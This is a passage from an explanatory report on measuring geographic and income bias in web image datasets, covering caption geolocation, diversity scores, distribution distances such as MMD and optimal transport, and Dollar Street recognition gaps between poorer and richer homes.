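2. A program looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of place names and their countries.
3. The model receives the caption again, together with these matches, and predicts the country. It has to decide, for example, whether "Cambridge" is in Britain or the United States, and whether "Buffalo" is a city or an animal.
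4. A classifier checks that the subject is visible, since a caption containing "house" may belong to a picture of the people inside.

For the last step, crowdworkers labelled roughly 600 images per subject. The classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false and missed detections.

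The researchers tested the method on 5,000 web captions that they had labelled by hand. Of the countries the method assigned, 91% were correct (its precision), and it found 93% of the countries in those labels (its recall). On 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Tajikistan, its precision was 95% and its recall was 91%. Matching words against the database without a language model had a precision of 13% on the same sentences.

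These tests measure whether the method finds the country that a caption refers to, which may differ from the country where someone took the photograph. In one of the study's examples, the located caption describes a wooden framed "American flag", which could hang in any country.

### Which countries the images come from

Across the three datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supply 48.0% of the located samples, Africa 3.8% and South America 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries account for 77.2%. Twelve of the top 15 countries are the same in all three datasets, so merging the datasets would add images without changing their geographic distribution much.

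Each continent's share of Re-LAION's located images varies by subject. Europe supplies 61% of the houses, and Asia has the largest share of jewellery. North America supplies 57% of the kitchens, Africa 1.7% and South America 0.2%. Such small shares are uncertain because, if about 9% of the assigned countries are wrong, a few North American kitchens wrongly assigned to Africa could noticeably change its total.

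A country's share correlates strongly with the size of its economy, at 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1. In Re-LAION, the correlation with population is only 0.26. Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar correlation with economic size using a simpler method, which matches captions against a fixed list of 3,413 names of countries, nationalities and cities. The average across five datasets, including one from Reddit and one from Wikipedia, was 0.78. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which counted country names in an earlier web dataset, also found that Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had few images relative to their populations.

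The simpler method can be badly wrong about individual countries. In Conceptual Captions, it ranked Iceland first, with 10.2% of located captions, just ahead of the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei suspect that repeated websites or clusters of similar content caused this. Another possible cause is that the method's list includes German country names. The German for Iceland is "Island", so a caption about any island might count as a mention of Iceland. The method also ignores capitalization, so a caption about a china cup could count as a mention of China.

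Caption language changes which countries appear. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share rises to 26.4%, second to Europe's 40.9%. Asia supplies 70% of the located images with Japanese captions and 93% of those with Hindi captions. Datasets that keep only English captions therefore lose much of the web's images from other regions. Africa's share never rose above 3.8% in any of the four languages studied (Spanish, Japanese, Hindi and Greek).

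The link with wealth also persists across languages. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the American share of Wikipedia images with French, German, Spanish and Japanese text was 8.5%, compared with 20.0% in an English sample. The ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the located images.

### Why indoor scenes are hardest to audit

These shares exclude captions that mention no place, which make up 55.1% of the Re-LAION sample, 57.6% of the DataComp sample and 58.0% of the Conceptual Captions sample. The 48% from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada is therefore about a fifth of all the images, and most of the rest have no known country.

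The missing captions are concentrated indoors. A hotel's caption usually includes its location because guests need it, whereas a typical kitchen caption reads "Kitchen and dining space". The pictures are also harder to place, as results from Basu and colleagues show:

| Subject | Re-LAION captions that name no place | Images for which GeoCLIP finds the right country |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet | 88% | 19% |
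| Living room | 85% | 16% |
| Kitchen | 83% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 80% | 29% |
| Car | 67% | 32% |
| Road | 41% | 55% |
| House | 37% | 40% |
| Hill | 27% | 60% |
| Hotel | 17% | 36% |

The figures in the second column are approximate, because the "right" countries came from the captions, some of which will be wrong. They are also for an older, specialised model. Large vision-language models are better at this task, but Basu and colleagues had no reliable way to check them on web datasets, where nobody knows the true locations. Developers could first measure a model's error on photographs with known origins, such as those in GeoDE, though web images may be harder.

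This gap is a serious problem for the household-objects app. Only 17% of Re-LAION's kitchen captions name a place, and 1.7% of those refer to Africa, or 0.3% of all the kitchens. If the developers assume nothing about the captions that name no place, the African share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 83%. Nobody would expect the upper figure, but the audit can't show whether the share is 1% or 5%, and that difference could matter a great deal to a developer with African users.

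The images whose captions name no place may come from a different mix of countries than the located ones. A shop that sells only to Americans has little reason to write "United States" under a picture of a kitchen, while a traveller in Morocco may well name the country. If that is common, the American share of the whole dataset is larger than its share of the located images.

### Comparison with real houses, cars and hotels

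An uneven map is not necessarily wrong, since landlocked countries should have few beaches. Basu and colleagues therefore compared eight subjects with outside statistics, such as the number of households for houses and United Nations tourism figures for hotels. For each country they took the ratio

share of the dataset's located images of a subject / share of that subject in the world

and counted the country as overrepresented if the ratio was at least 1.5, and as underrepresented if it was below 1/1.5, or 0.67.

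In Re-LAION, 47.5% of countries had too few images of houses and 14.5% had too many. For cars, the figures were 47.1% and 21.1%, and for hotels 37.3% and 21.0%. Averaged over the eight subjects, about a third of countries were underrepresented and another third overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often had too few images.

Some of the reference figures are crude. The study measured mountains by average elevation and jewellery by exports, so a high, flat plateau counts as mountainous and a country that imports its jewellery appears to have none. It also gave every country equal weight, so Tuvalu counts as much as India.

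Developers can still use the method if they replace the world's share with their users' share. Region C of the app has 4% of the training images and 30% of the users, a ratio of 0.13. Region A has 74% of the images and 30% of the users, a ratio of 2.5.

### More images need not mean more variety

A thousand photographs of similar roads may teach a model less than two hundred of different ones. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a way to estimate how many distinct images a collection effectively contains. A network first turns each of the N images into an embedding. The next step is to calculate the similarity of every pair, usually from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and arrange the results in a square table K. The table K/N has N characteristic numbers, its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and reflect how the images cluster. The score is

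V = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The sum is again Shannon entropy, computed from eigenvalues instead of category shares, so the method needs no labels. A hundred identical images score 1, and a hundred completely unrelated ones score 100.

Basu and colleagues calculated the score for every combination of country and subject with more than 100 images. Kitchens and bedrooms were the least varied subjects in Re-LAION, at 4.6 each, while shops scored about 16. Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the average correlation was only 0.54 in Re-LAION (0.67 in DataComp). For kitchens in Re-LAION, it was 0.36.

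Roads in Norway and Mexico illustrate the difference. Re-LAION has 715 located images of Norwegian roads, which score 8.8, and 274 of Mexican roads, which score 14.0. Most of the Norwegian images show a road through scenery. The Mexican ones also include cars and people, and their captions mention police and migrants.

The Mexican collection is more varied, but part of that variety comes from news events, so it may not cover Mexican roads any better. *The Vendi Score* lets users specify which kind of variety counts by choosing the similarity measure. Basu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings, which reflect everything in the picture. An auditor could measure the variety of the roads alone by cropping the images or using embeddings that respond mainly to road surface and layout.

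The standard score is also fairly insensitive to rare images. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises it with a setting q, called the order:

V_q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

As q approaches 1, this becomes the original score. Suppose a collection has 90 copies of one kettle photograph and ten other pictures that resemble nothing else in it. The original score is 1.7. With q = 0.1 the score is 9.1, close to the number of distinct pictures, 11, and with infinite q it is 1.1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends a low q for measuring diversity and an infinite q for detecting duplicates. A low q therefore suits developers who worry about missing charcoal stoves.

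### Who takes the photographs

Photographs taken in a country may show little of what its residents see. Naggita and colleagues found 129,518 Flickr photographs with coordinates in a search for Switzerland, about 18 times as many as the 7,303 they found for Sierra Leone, which has a similar population. They also compared the home locations listed in the photographers' profiles for samples of 2,000 images per country. Foreigners took 2.7 times as many of the Sierra Leone pictures as locals did, but 31% fewer of the Swiss ones.

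The contrast is less clear in the full collection, where foreigners took more pictures than locals did for both countries, 39% more for Switzerland and 329% more for Sierra Leone. Profiles are also imperfect evidence, since an emigrant visiting home counts as a foreigner.

Naggita and colleagues worry that such collections show African life as outsiders see it, in public and outdoors. Visitors seem to be only part of the explanation. In the study's data, about 78% of the African photographs were outdoor scenes and 90% showed public places, but the European figures were almost identical, even though locals took most of the European photographs. People seem to use Flickr mainly for public, outdoor scenes wherever they live, so more local photographers would not necessarily supply the missing photographs of kitchens.

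The shortage is worse in Africa because there are few photographs overall. If a tenth of the 7,303 photographs for Sierra Leone show private settings, that leaves about 730 from 18 years, before selecting for any particular object. Around 80% of the African images also have an "All Rights Reserved" licence.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *REVISE*, examined the same question in YFCC100M, a very large Flickr dataset. They estimated that visitors took most of the photographs for about 47% of the 196 countries in it. They inferred this from the tags and from whether the caption was in a local language, which they call an imperfect proxy. A Kenyan who writes in French, for example, might count as a visitor. Using their tool, they found no notable difference in appearance between locals' and tourists' pictures. A general visual comparison could miss differences that matter for particular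 objects, but the result is a reason not to treat every visitor's photograph as misleading.

### What kind of pictures a dataset contains

REVISE is an open-source tool that takes a dataset with its annotations and reports unusual patterns in objects, people and geography. In COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday scenes, it showed that ovens and refrigerators were each about twice as common as the average appliance, while toasters were rare. Aeroplanes were usually large in the picture because few were in the air. In YFCC100M, the tag "dish" usually meant food in East Asia but often a plate or a satellite dish elsewhere.

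The tool can also combine images with outside statistics. In New York driving videos, for example, richer postal districts had more images per square mile and per resident. But the results depend on the available annotations, and the tool cannot show which patterns are problems. Mosques were 30 times as frequent among the tags for Iran as among those for other countries, though that difference may be accurate.

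Datasets can also differ in ways other than geography. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a network to tell whether an image came from YFCC, Conceptual Captions or DataComp. If all three were fair samples of the same visual world, the network could do no better than chance, or 33%. It was right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 62% when the input was only the objects' names and bounding boxes, and 49% when it was only the image's average colour.

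To find out how the datasets differed, Zeng and colleagues ran object detectors over the images and had a vision-language model describe them. YFCC had the most outdoor scenes, with traffic lights, buildings and groups of people. Conceptual Captions had more rooms and dining tables. DataComp had many images of single products on white backgrounds, and the fewest different objects per image.

These differences probably come from how the makers collected the images. Flickr users share photos of outings and landscapes, whereas web pages contain advertisements and graphics. DataComp's makers also kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to centre on one object. For the household-objects app, Conceptual Captions looks like the closest match of the three, since a kettle on a white background lacks the clutter of a real worktop. But 82% of its kitchen captions name no place, so the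 developers would struggle to find out whose kitchens the images show.

The same approach can provide rough labels for industry sector. Detectors and generated descriptions can pick out hospital wards, warehouses or building sites. Web addresses are probably more useful for identifying sector than geography, because a machine-tool maker's website is likely to show machine tools. Developers would need to check a few hundred of these labels by hand. The detectors that Zeng and colleagues used recognise between 150 and 1,203 kinds of object, and they would not count specialised equipment outside those lists even if the dataset contained thousands of pictures of it.

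## Measuring the gap between the dataset and the users' images

Once developers have a random sample of user images and know roughly what the dataset contains, they can calculate how much the two differ. The simplest measure requires only the number of images in each category. Other measures compare the images themselves, which reveals more but makes the result depend on how a neural network represents them.

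### Comparing category shares

Total variation is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

TV = ½ Σ |d_i − u_i|

Here d_i is category i's share of the dataset and u_i is its share of the user images. The distance is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the two collections have no category in common. For the app's three regions, if everyone sends the same number of photographs, the distance is ½ × (0.44 + 0.18 + 0.26) = 0.44. The developers would therefore have to replace 44,000 of their 100,000 images to match the users' regions. If people in region B each send twice as many photographs as people in the other regions, the distance rises to 0.53.

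Total variation covers only the categories that someone has counted. A dataset could match the users' regions perfectly and still contain only showroom kitchens. Finer categories would reveal this, but they also add noise. With 500 equally common kinds of object and a sample of 2,000 user images, total variation would be about 0.20 even if the true shares were identical. The measure also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing gas stoves with electric ones counts as much as replacing charcoal stoves with electric ones.

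### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A classifier can find differences between the dataset and the users' images that the developers didn't think to measure. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to a 2004 proposal by Friedman, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a simple version. The developers mix equal numbers of images from both sets, label each one "dataset" or "user", and train a network on part of the mixture. They measure how often it labels the remaining images correctly. If both sets have the same distribution, its accuracy should be close to 50%.

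If the classifier labels a fraction a of new images correctly, the total variation between the two sets is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. For the app, a classifier given only the region could label every photograph from region A "dataset" and the rest "user". It would be right 72% of the time, so the bound is 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44, the same value as before.

The classifier's accuracy is more informative than its statistical significance. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be luck, but with 100,000 the threshold falls to 50.3%, so even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, suggest finding out what the difference consists of by looking at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new set. For the app, these might be images of single burners on tables.

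Images that seem unlike the dataset might also just have an unusual file size. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), networks identified which of three datasets a web image came from with up to 92.7% accuracy. With six datasets, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 17% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that much of this success comes from image resolution, because datasets store images at different sizes and resizing them to a common format leaves faint traces. They point out that a network with only 7,000 parameters got 72.4% right on one set of three datasets, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%.

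Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by their embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained to give the same embedding to different crops and sizes of a picture. The groups matched the datasets hardly better than chance. This result probably understates the difference between the datasets, because grouping separates images by their largest differences, such as animals versus vehicles, and all the datasets may contain similar proportions of each. Zeng and colleagues' network could also identify which dataset an image came from using only the names and positions of its objects, which should carry little trace of resolution.

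If an app's users send phone photographs and the training images come from the web, a classifier trained to tell them apart might score almost 100% from resolution and compression alone. The developers then couldn't tell which of two candidate datasets was closer to their users' images. A classifier that receives detected objects or written descriptions instead of pixels would be more useful.

### Comparing average similarity

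Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids training a classifier. It uses the average similarity of pairs of embeddings:

MMD² = average within the dataset + average within the user images − 2 × average between the two

The similarity of two embeddings x and y is typically exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Suppose the average similarities are 0.60 within the dataset, 0.50 within the user images and 0.45 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. If the two sets had the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to 0. To check whether a value could be due to chance, developers shuffle the images between the sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets give an MMD² at least as large.

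The result depends on σ, which determines how far apart two embeddings must be to count as different. If σ is large, a one-burner and a four-burner stove count as almost identical, and replacing one with the other hardly changes the score. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the images. The method is also limited by how many pairs it must compare, since 100,000 images form about 5 billion. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 new images.

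In their experiments, which simulated changes to small pictures of digits and objects, the most sensitive approach compared a trained model's outputs on the two sets. The app's developers could do this by comparing how often, and how confidently, the app answers "kettle" on each set. This takes little work, but it would miss any change in the images that doesn't affect the app's outputs.

### Optimal transport

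Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list MMD among the measures of reflection, together with a distance based on optimal transport. The usual picture for the latter is two piles of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. For images, the earth is the weight of each image in its set, and the distance travelled is the difference between two embeddings:

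OT = minimum over all plans π of Σ π_ij × c_ij

Here c_ij measures how much dataset image i must change to become user image j, and π_ij is the weight that the plan moves from i to j. The plan must move all of each dataset image's weight, and the total moved to each user image must equal that image's own weight.

Suppose the dataset and the user sample contain three stoves each, with these invented costs:

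| Dataset image | User's single burner | User's four-burner stove | User's charcoal stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showroom stove | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Camping stove | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two-burner hob | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

There are six ways to pair them. The pairing with the smallest total distance, 0.8, matches the showroom stove with the four-burner stove (0.2), the camping stove with the charcoal stove (0.4) and the hob with the single burner (0.2). Each image has a weight of one third, so the distance between the two sets is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. The camping stove is closer to the single burner, at 0.3, but pairing those two would leave the hob to match the charcoal stove at 0.7, and the smallest possible total would then be 1.2.

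Unlike total variation, optimal transport takes into account how different the categories are. If every pair of the app's three regions differed by 1, the distance between the dataset and the users would be 0.44, the same as the total variation. Suppose instead that homes in regions A and B look alike, with a difference of 0.1, while homes in C differ from both by 0.8. The optimal plan moves 18% of the weight from A to B and 26% from A to C, which gives a distance of 0.018 + 0.208, or about 0.23. The shortage of images from C accounts for 59% of the total variation but 92% of the transport distance, so the developers would know to fix that shortage first.

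Finding the exact plan for thousands of images is slow. Most software therefore adds a small penalty that favours spreading each image's weight over several partners, which makes the problem much faster to solve. With this penalty, even two identical sets would have a nonzero distance. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each set's penalised distance to itself.

### Predicting how well a model transfers between countries

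A distance is more useful if it predicts how much accuracy a model will lose. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, tested this for pairs of countries with a method called GeoSpOT. It is a form of optimal transport in which the cost of matching two images combines how they look with where they come from:

cost = λ × (difference between images) + (1 − λ) × (difference between locations)

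The first difference is between image embeddings from ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet. The second can be the distance in kilometres or the difference between two location embeddings, which a network computes from coordinates alone. GeoCLIP, which estimates where a photograph was taken, includes one such network. Its developers trained it to match coordinates with photographs from Flickr, so places where people take similar photographs should get similar embeddings. SatCLIP also includes a location network, trained to match coordinates with satellite images.

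For every pair of countries, Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on data from the first country with one trained on data from the second, testing both on data from the second. The loss is the difference between their accuracies divided by the second model's accuracy. If the second model gets 60% right and the first gets 45%, the loss is 25%.

They did this with Geo-YFCC, a collection of 1.1 million Flickr photographs from 62 countries with 1,261 labels. They also used satellite images of 25 countries and photographs from 19 countries in GeoDE, for which paid contributors photographed 40 kinds of object. The table gives the rank correlation between the distance and the loss. A value of 1 means that sorting the pairs by distance also sorts them by loss, and 0 means no relation.

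| What the distance uses | Geo-YFCC | GeoDE | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GeoCLIP location embeddings | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Images and GeoCLIP | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| SatCLIP location embeddings | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Kilometres | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Images and kilometres | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

On Geo-YFCC, the combined distance is a fairly good guide, and much better than distance in kilometres. Adding kilometres to the image embeddings made the prediction worse (0.59 instead of 0.71). GeoCLIP's location embeddings did almost as well as the image embeddings and need only coordinates, so a developer could get a rough estimate for a country without any photographs from it. The Geo-YFCC result may overstate how well GeoCLIP works, since both draw on Flickr, but GeoCLIP also did well on satellite images.

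The much weaker result on GeoDE matters more for the household-objects app, because GeoDE's subjects are closer to what the app's users photograph. The result may be weaker because GeoDE contains similar numbers of each object from every region. On Flickr, countries also differ in what people choose to photograph, and a distance between whole collections can reflect that. GeoDE's regions differ mostly in how the objects look, which seems harder to measure. With a rank correlation of 0.38, the distance could help decide which countries to examine first, but it would often put two countries in the wrong order.

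The combined figures give images and locations equal weight (λ = 0.5). Other values worked better on some datasets, and Zhang and colleagues have no principled way to choose one in advance.

### Choosing source countries on a budget

Zhang and colleagues also used the distance to decide which countries training images should come from. They first picked the country whose images were closest to the target country's. They then kept adding whichever country brought the combined pool closest to the target, until they had the desired number of countries. The final training set contained the same number of images from each chosen country.

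They tested this on Geo-YFCC with China, Brazil and the United States as targets, using 2,000 images from one, two or five other countries. Choosing the source countries by any version of the distance gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random. For China, accuracy rose as the number of source countries went from one to five, and the best selection of two or five countries also did better than spreading the 2,000 images over all the other countries. For Brazil, extra countries made little difference.

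For the United States, adding countries lowered accuracy. Canada ranked first under every version of the distance, and because the budget was fixed at 2,000 images, each added country replaced some of the Canadian ones. With five countries, only 400 images were Canadian. The result shows that replacing images from a closely matched source with more varied ones can lower accuracy, but not that adding other countries' images to the full Canadian set would.

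The procedure chooses countries that match the target well as a group, even if they aren't the nearest ones. For Brazil, it chose Argentina, Colombia, France and Portugal because together they matched Brazil better than its closest individual matches did. With budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 images, selection still beat random choice, and it matched or beat using all countries when the number of source countries was right. A developer would need some labelled images from the target country to find that number.

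### Describing the differences in words

Developers can't tell from a distance of 0.3 which images to add. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes differences between sets of images in short phrases, such as "people wearing work vests". It compares objects of one kind at a time, because a whole street scene contains too many things to compare together.

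First, the software cuts out each object with some of its surroundings and marks it with a red box. A vision-language model then looks at 20 random cut-outs from each set and suggests ten differences, and repeats this twice with new samples. Finally, a second model compares each suggestion with all the images in both sets. A suggestion's score is the chance that it fits a random image from the first set better than one from the second. A score of 0.5 means it fits both sets equally well.

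Truetsch and colleagues tested the method on pairs of sets with a known difference. Its first suggestion was right in 73% of cases for web images and 56% for cut-outs from driving datasets, sorted by existing labels. One of its top five was right in 88% and 78% of cases, respectively. A language model graded the suggestions, with half marks for partial matches, and its marks matched a person's about 80% of the time. A faster version, in which one model looked at 100 images from each set and ranked the differences itself, was less reliable. When the researchers shuffled the two sets together so that no real difference remained, the faster version still reported the original difference in 35% of cases.

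A realistic trial compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston. Five of the top eight phrases concerned construction workers, and labels or public statistics supported all eight. A company moving its vehicles from Boston to Singapore could then test how well they detect people in work vests. Another phrase was "people wearing t-shirts", which is true but probably harmless.

The method often misses rare differences. Accuracy held up until about half the images in each set were unrelated to the difference, then fell quickly. The small samples make such misses hard to avoid. If one in 2,000 stove photographs shows a charcoal stove, three samples of 20 have only a 3% chance of including one. Truetsch and colleagues give the example of ambulances, which make up 42 of the 784,444 vehicles in one driving dataset.

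### Does variety predict accuracy?

Measures such as the Vendi score describe how varied a dataset is without comparing it to anything. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied training sets produce better classifiers. Every classifier was almost perfect on altered pictures of handwritten digits, so there was little difference in performance to predict. They also trained models to detect a collapsed lung, using 108,076 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The training sets contained images from all the patients, only women, only men, or only one of two scanners.

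Variety alone did not predict performance well. For the X-rays, the measures of variety in images and patient data had rank correlations of at most 0.4 with the models' performance. The Vendi score computed from a network's embeddings was higher for the images from one Philips scanner (6.07) than for the full set (5.24). But the model trained on the Philips images ranked a sick patient above a healthy one only 65% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on the full set.

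The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of embeddings, was a better guide. It measured how far each training set was from the test images, so it could show when a set was varied in the wrong way. A measure of variety in the radiologists' written reports correlated even more strongly, at 0.8, but its values were identical to two decimal places. With only five training sets, none of these correlations is precise, and the number of disease cases in each set, which ranged from 36 to 306, must also have affected the results. Still, the results suggest that developers should measure how close their training images are to their own users' images before they pay for more varied ones.

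### What embeddings leave out

MMD, optimal transport and FID detect only differences that the embeddings preserve. If a network gives charcoal stoves and plant pots the same embedding, replacing the stoves in a dataset with plant pots won't change the dataset's measured distance from the user images. This is a particular risk when the network learned from the same skewed web images the developers are checking, because those images contain few examples of what is missing.

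Several results suggest that standard embeddings capture local differences poorly. *CultureCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP often struggles with objects that look similar but have different cultural meanings. *GeoMetric* (2026) plotted CLIP-based embeddings of 18,000 photographs in two dimensions, and the points from different continents overlapped substantially, though such a plot shows only part of the information in the embeddings.

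The largest measured effect comes from *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tried to sort street photographs into eight areas of Greater Los Angeles. A simple classifier on CLIP's original embeddings got 39% right, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Training CLIP itself further on these photographs raised accuracy to between 76% and 82%. Lee and colleagues warn that the lower score doesn't prove the original embeddings lacked the information. More than half the test images also came from the same spots as training images, so the retrained models may partly have memorised places. Still, photographs from different areas evidently differed in ways that the original embeddings made hard to use, so a distance based on those embeddings would probably understate the difference.

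Some evidence also suggests that embedding distances don't have a strong geographic bias. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports a study in which people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia judged which of two pictures showed an object more like the one in a reference picture. When the embeddings placed one picture much closer to the reference, people almost always chose that picture too. When the two were about equally close, agreement between people and the embeddings was near chance. CLIP and DINOv2 matched people's choices better than the older Inception network did, and the pattern was similar wherever the judges lived and the pictures came from. For everyday objects such as bags and cars, large differences in distance therefore seem trustworthy, and small ones much less so.

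Comparing several networks is a sensible check, but agreement between them can be misleading because related models may fail to distinguish the same kinds of image. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that three versions of CLIP ranked datasets by distance in much the same order. The app's developers could test for a known failure of this kind by collecting 100 photographs each of charcoal stoves and plant pots and checking whether a simple classifier can separate their embeddings.

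### Why distance does not settle accuracy

Even with perfect embeddings, a small distance wouldn't guarantee good accuracy, because the measures average over all the images. Charcoal stoves appear in one in 2,000 user images. If the distance between two images is at most 1, leaving stoves out of the dataset entirely adds at most 0.0005 to the transport distance, yet the app could fail on every image of one. The measures described here also don't take the correct answers into account. Two sets of photographs could be identical even though people in one region use a different name for the pot in the picture.

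A training set that closely matches the users' images can also contain a misleading pattern. In the X-ray study by Sourget and colleagues, the full training set was by far the closest to the test images. But 270 of its 306 cases of collapsed lung came from the Philips scanner, so a model could treat the texture of that scanner's images as a sign of disease. On test images from the other scanner, the model trained on the full set did little better than guessing, while one trained only on Philips images did somewhat better. The test set had just three sick patients from the other scanner, so this result points to a possible problem but doesn't reliably measure its size.

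A large distance between the dataset and the users' images may come from a harmless difference, such as in image resolution or t-shirts. Rabanser and colleagues note that data change constantly in practice and that many of the changes do little damage.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked well when the test images had artificial noise or blur, but often failed on differences that arise naturally. One method uses optimal transport to compare a model's predicted labels with the labels in its validation data. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy on one set of artificially degraded pictures. For waterbirds pictured on land, the correlation was −0.96, so the models it rated highest tended to be the worst. Models that have learned to associate waterbirds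 with water can misclassify such pictures with high confidence.

Labels are therefore hard to avoid, but a distance measure can reduce the number needed for a first check. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the images that a classifier most confidently identifies as coming from users, then scoring the model on them. If the app names most of them correctly, the difference is probably harmless. If it fails, the developers know which images to examine. These are the least typical photographs, however, so estimating how often the app fails overall requires labels for a random sample of user images.

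## How geography and income change scenes and error rates

The best evidence on whose photographs a model gets wrong comes from pictures of household objects. The Dollar Street dataset pairs pictures from homes around the world with each family's income, and recognition systems make more mistakes on the pictures from poorer homes. Newer models make fewer mistakes at every income level, but the gap between rich and poor homes is still large. Part of that gap comes from the dataset's labels.

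### What changes from home to home

Sometimes the object itself looks different. When DeVries and colleagues gave six recognition systems a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal, every system's first guess was "food". Further guesses included cheese, bread and confectionery.

An object's surroundings also affect how models label it. For soap in a British home, the labels included "sink", "faucet" and "bathroom accessory", and one system came closest with "soap dispenser". A model that has learned to associate soap with sinks, or toothbrushes with bathrooms, can't use those cues in a home without a sink or bathroom.

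The label may also fit one way of life better than another. In Dollar Street, "refrigerator" can mean the pots and pans that a poorer family uses to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Malawian family living on $84 a month, whose "toothpaste" is charcoal. A model that answers "charcoal" is marked wrong even though it has described the picture correctly.

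Finally, the photograph may be harder to read because the room is dark or something blocks the view.

These differences need different fixes. More photographs of Nepalese soap could teach a model what the soap looks like, but they wouldn't correct a label that doesn't describe the picture.

### The first tests by income

A team of photographers made Dollar Street to let people compare everyday life at different income levels. The version that DeVries and colleagues used in 2019 covered 264 homes in 54 countries. A later version has 38,479 images from 63 countries, though the number per country ranges from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India. Monthly incomes run from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices.

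DeVries and colleagues dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 photographs in 117 categories. They tested the cloud services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM offered in February 2019, along with a network trained only on public images. Each system had its own vocabulary, so people judged whether any of its top five predictions matched the photograph's label. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

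Poor and rich homes are mostly in different countries, so either income or location could explain this result. To separate them, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, which suggests income matters even within one country.

The 2,221 photographs from India are weaker evidence than they seem, because they probably came from few homes. Across the whole dataset, each home supplied an average of about 77 test photographs. If Indian homes were typical, the photographs came from about 29 homes, with only two or three in each income group of roughly 200 photographs. One unusually dark home could therefore noticeably lower a group's accuracy.

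### Visual features that go with errors

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) looked for the visual differences behind the gap. Ten annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same category. They marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour and lighting, set the photograph apart. The typical pictures were mostly those that a standard network had identified correctly with the most confidence, so the annotations describe how a photograph differs from pictures that are easy for a network to recognise.

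Texture differed most between income groups. Annotators chose it for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from medium-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

The researchers then tested CLIP, whose accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. For each factor, they calculated an error ratio:

(share of the errors with the factor − share of all images with it) / share of all images with it

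A ratio of 0 means that the factor is no more common among the errors than elsewhere, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. Over the whole dataset, the ratio was 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion (something blocking the view) and 0.73 for objects that looked small in the picture. For low-income homes, the highest ratios were 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for occlusion and 0.9 for darker lighting. For high-income homes, the highest ratio was 2.8, for objects that looked small.

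The low-income ratios probably exaggerate each factor's harm. They seem to compare misclassified photographs from poor homes with photographs from all homes. If so, texture would have a high ratio even if it caused no errors, because annotators chose it so often for poor homes.

The researchers also measured how much the photographs in each category differed between income groups. Roofs, ceilings and radios differed a lot, while pens and phones hardly differed. The accuracy gap between income groups was three times as large in the quarter of categories that differed most as in the quarter that differed least. This is consistent with the objects' appearance causing many of the errors.

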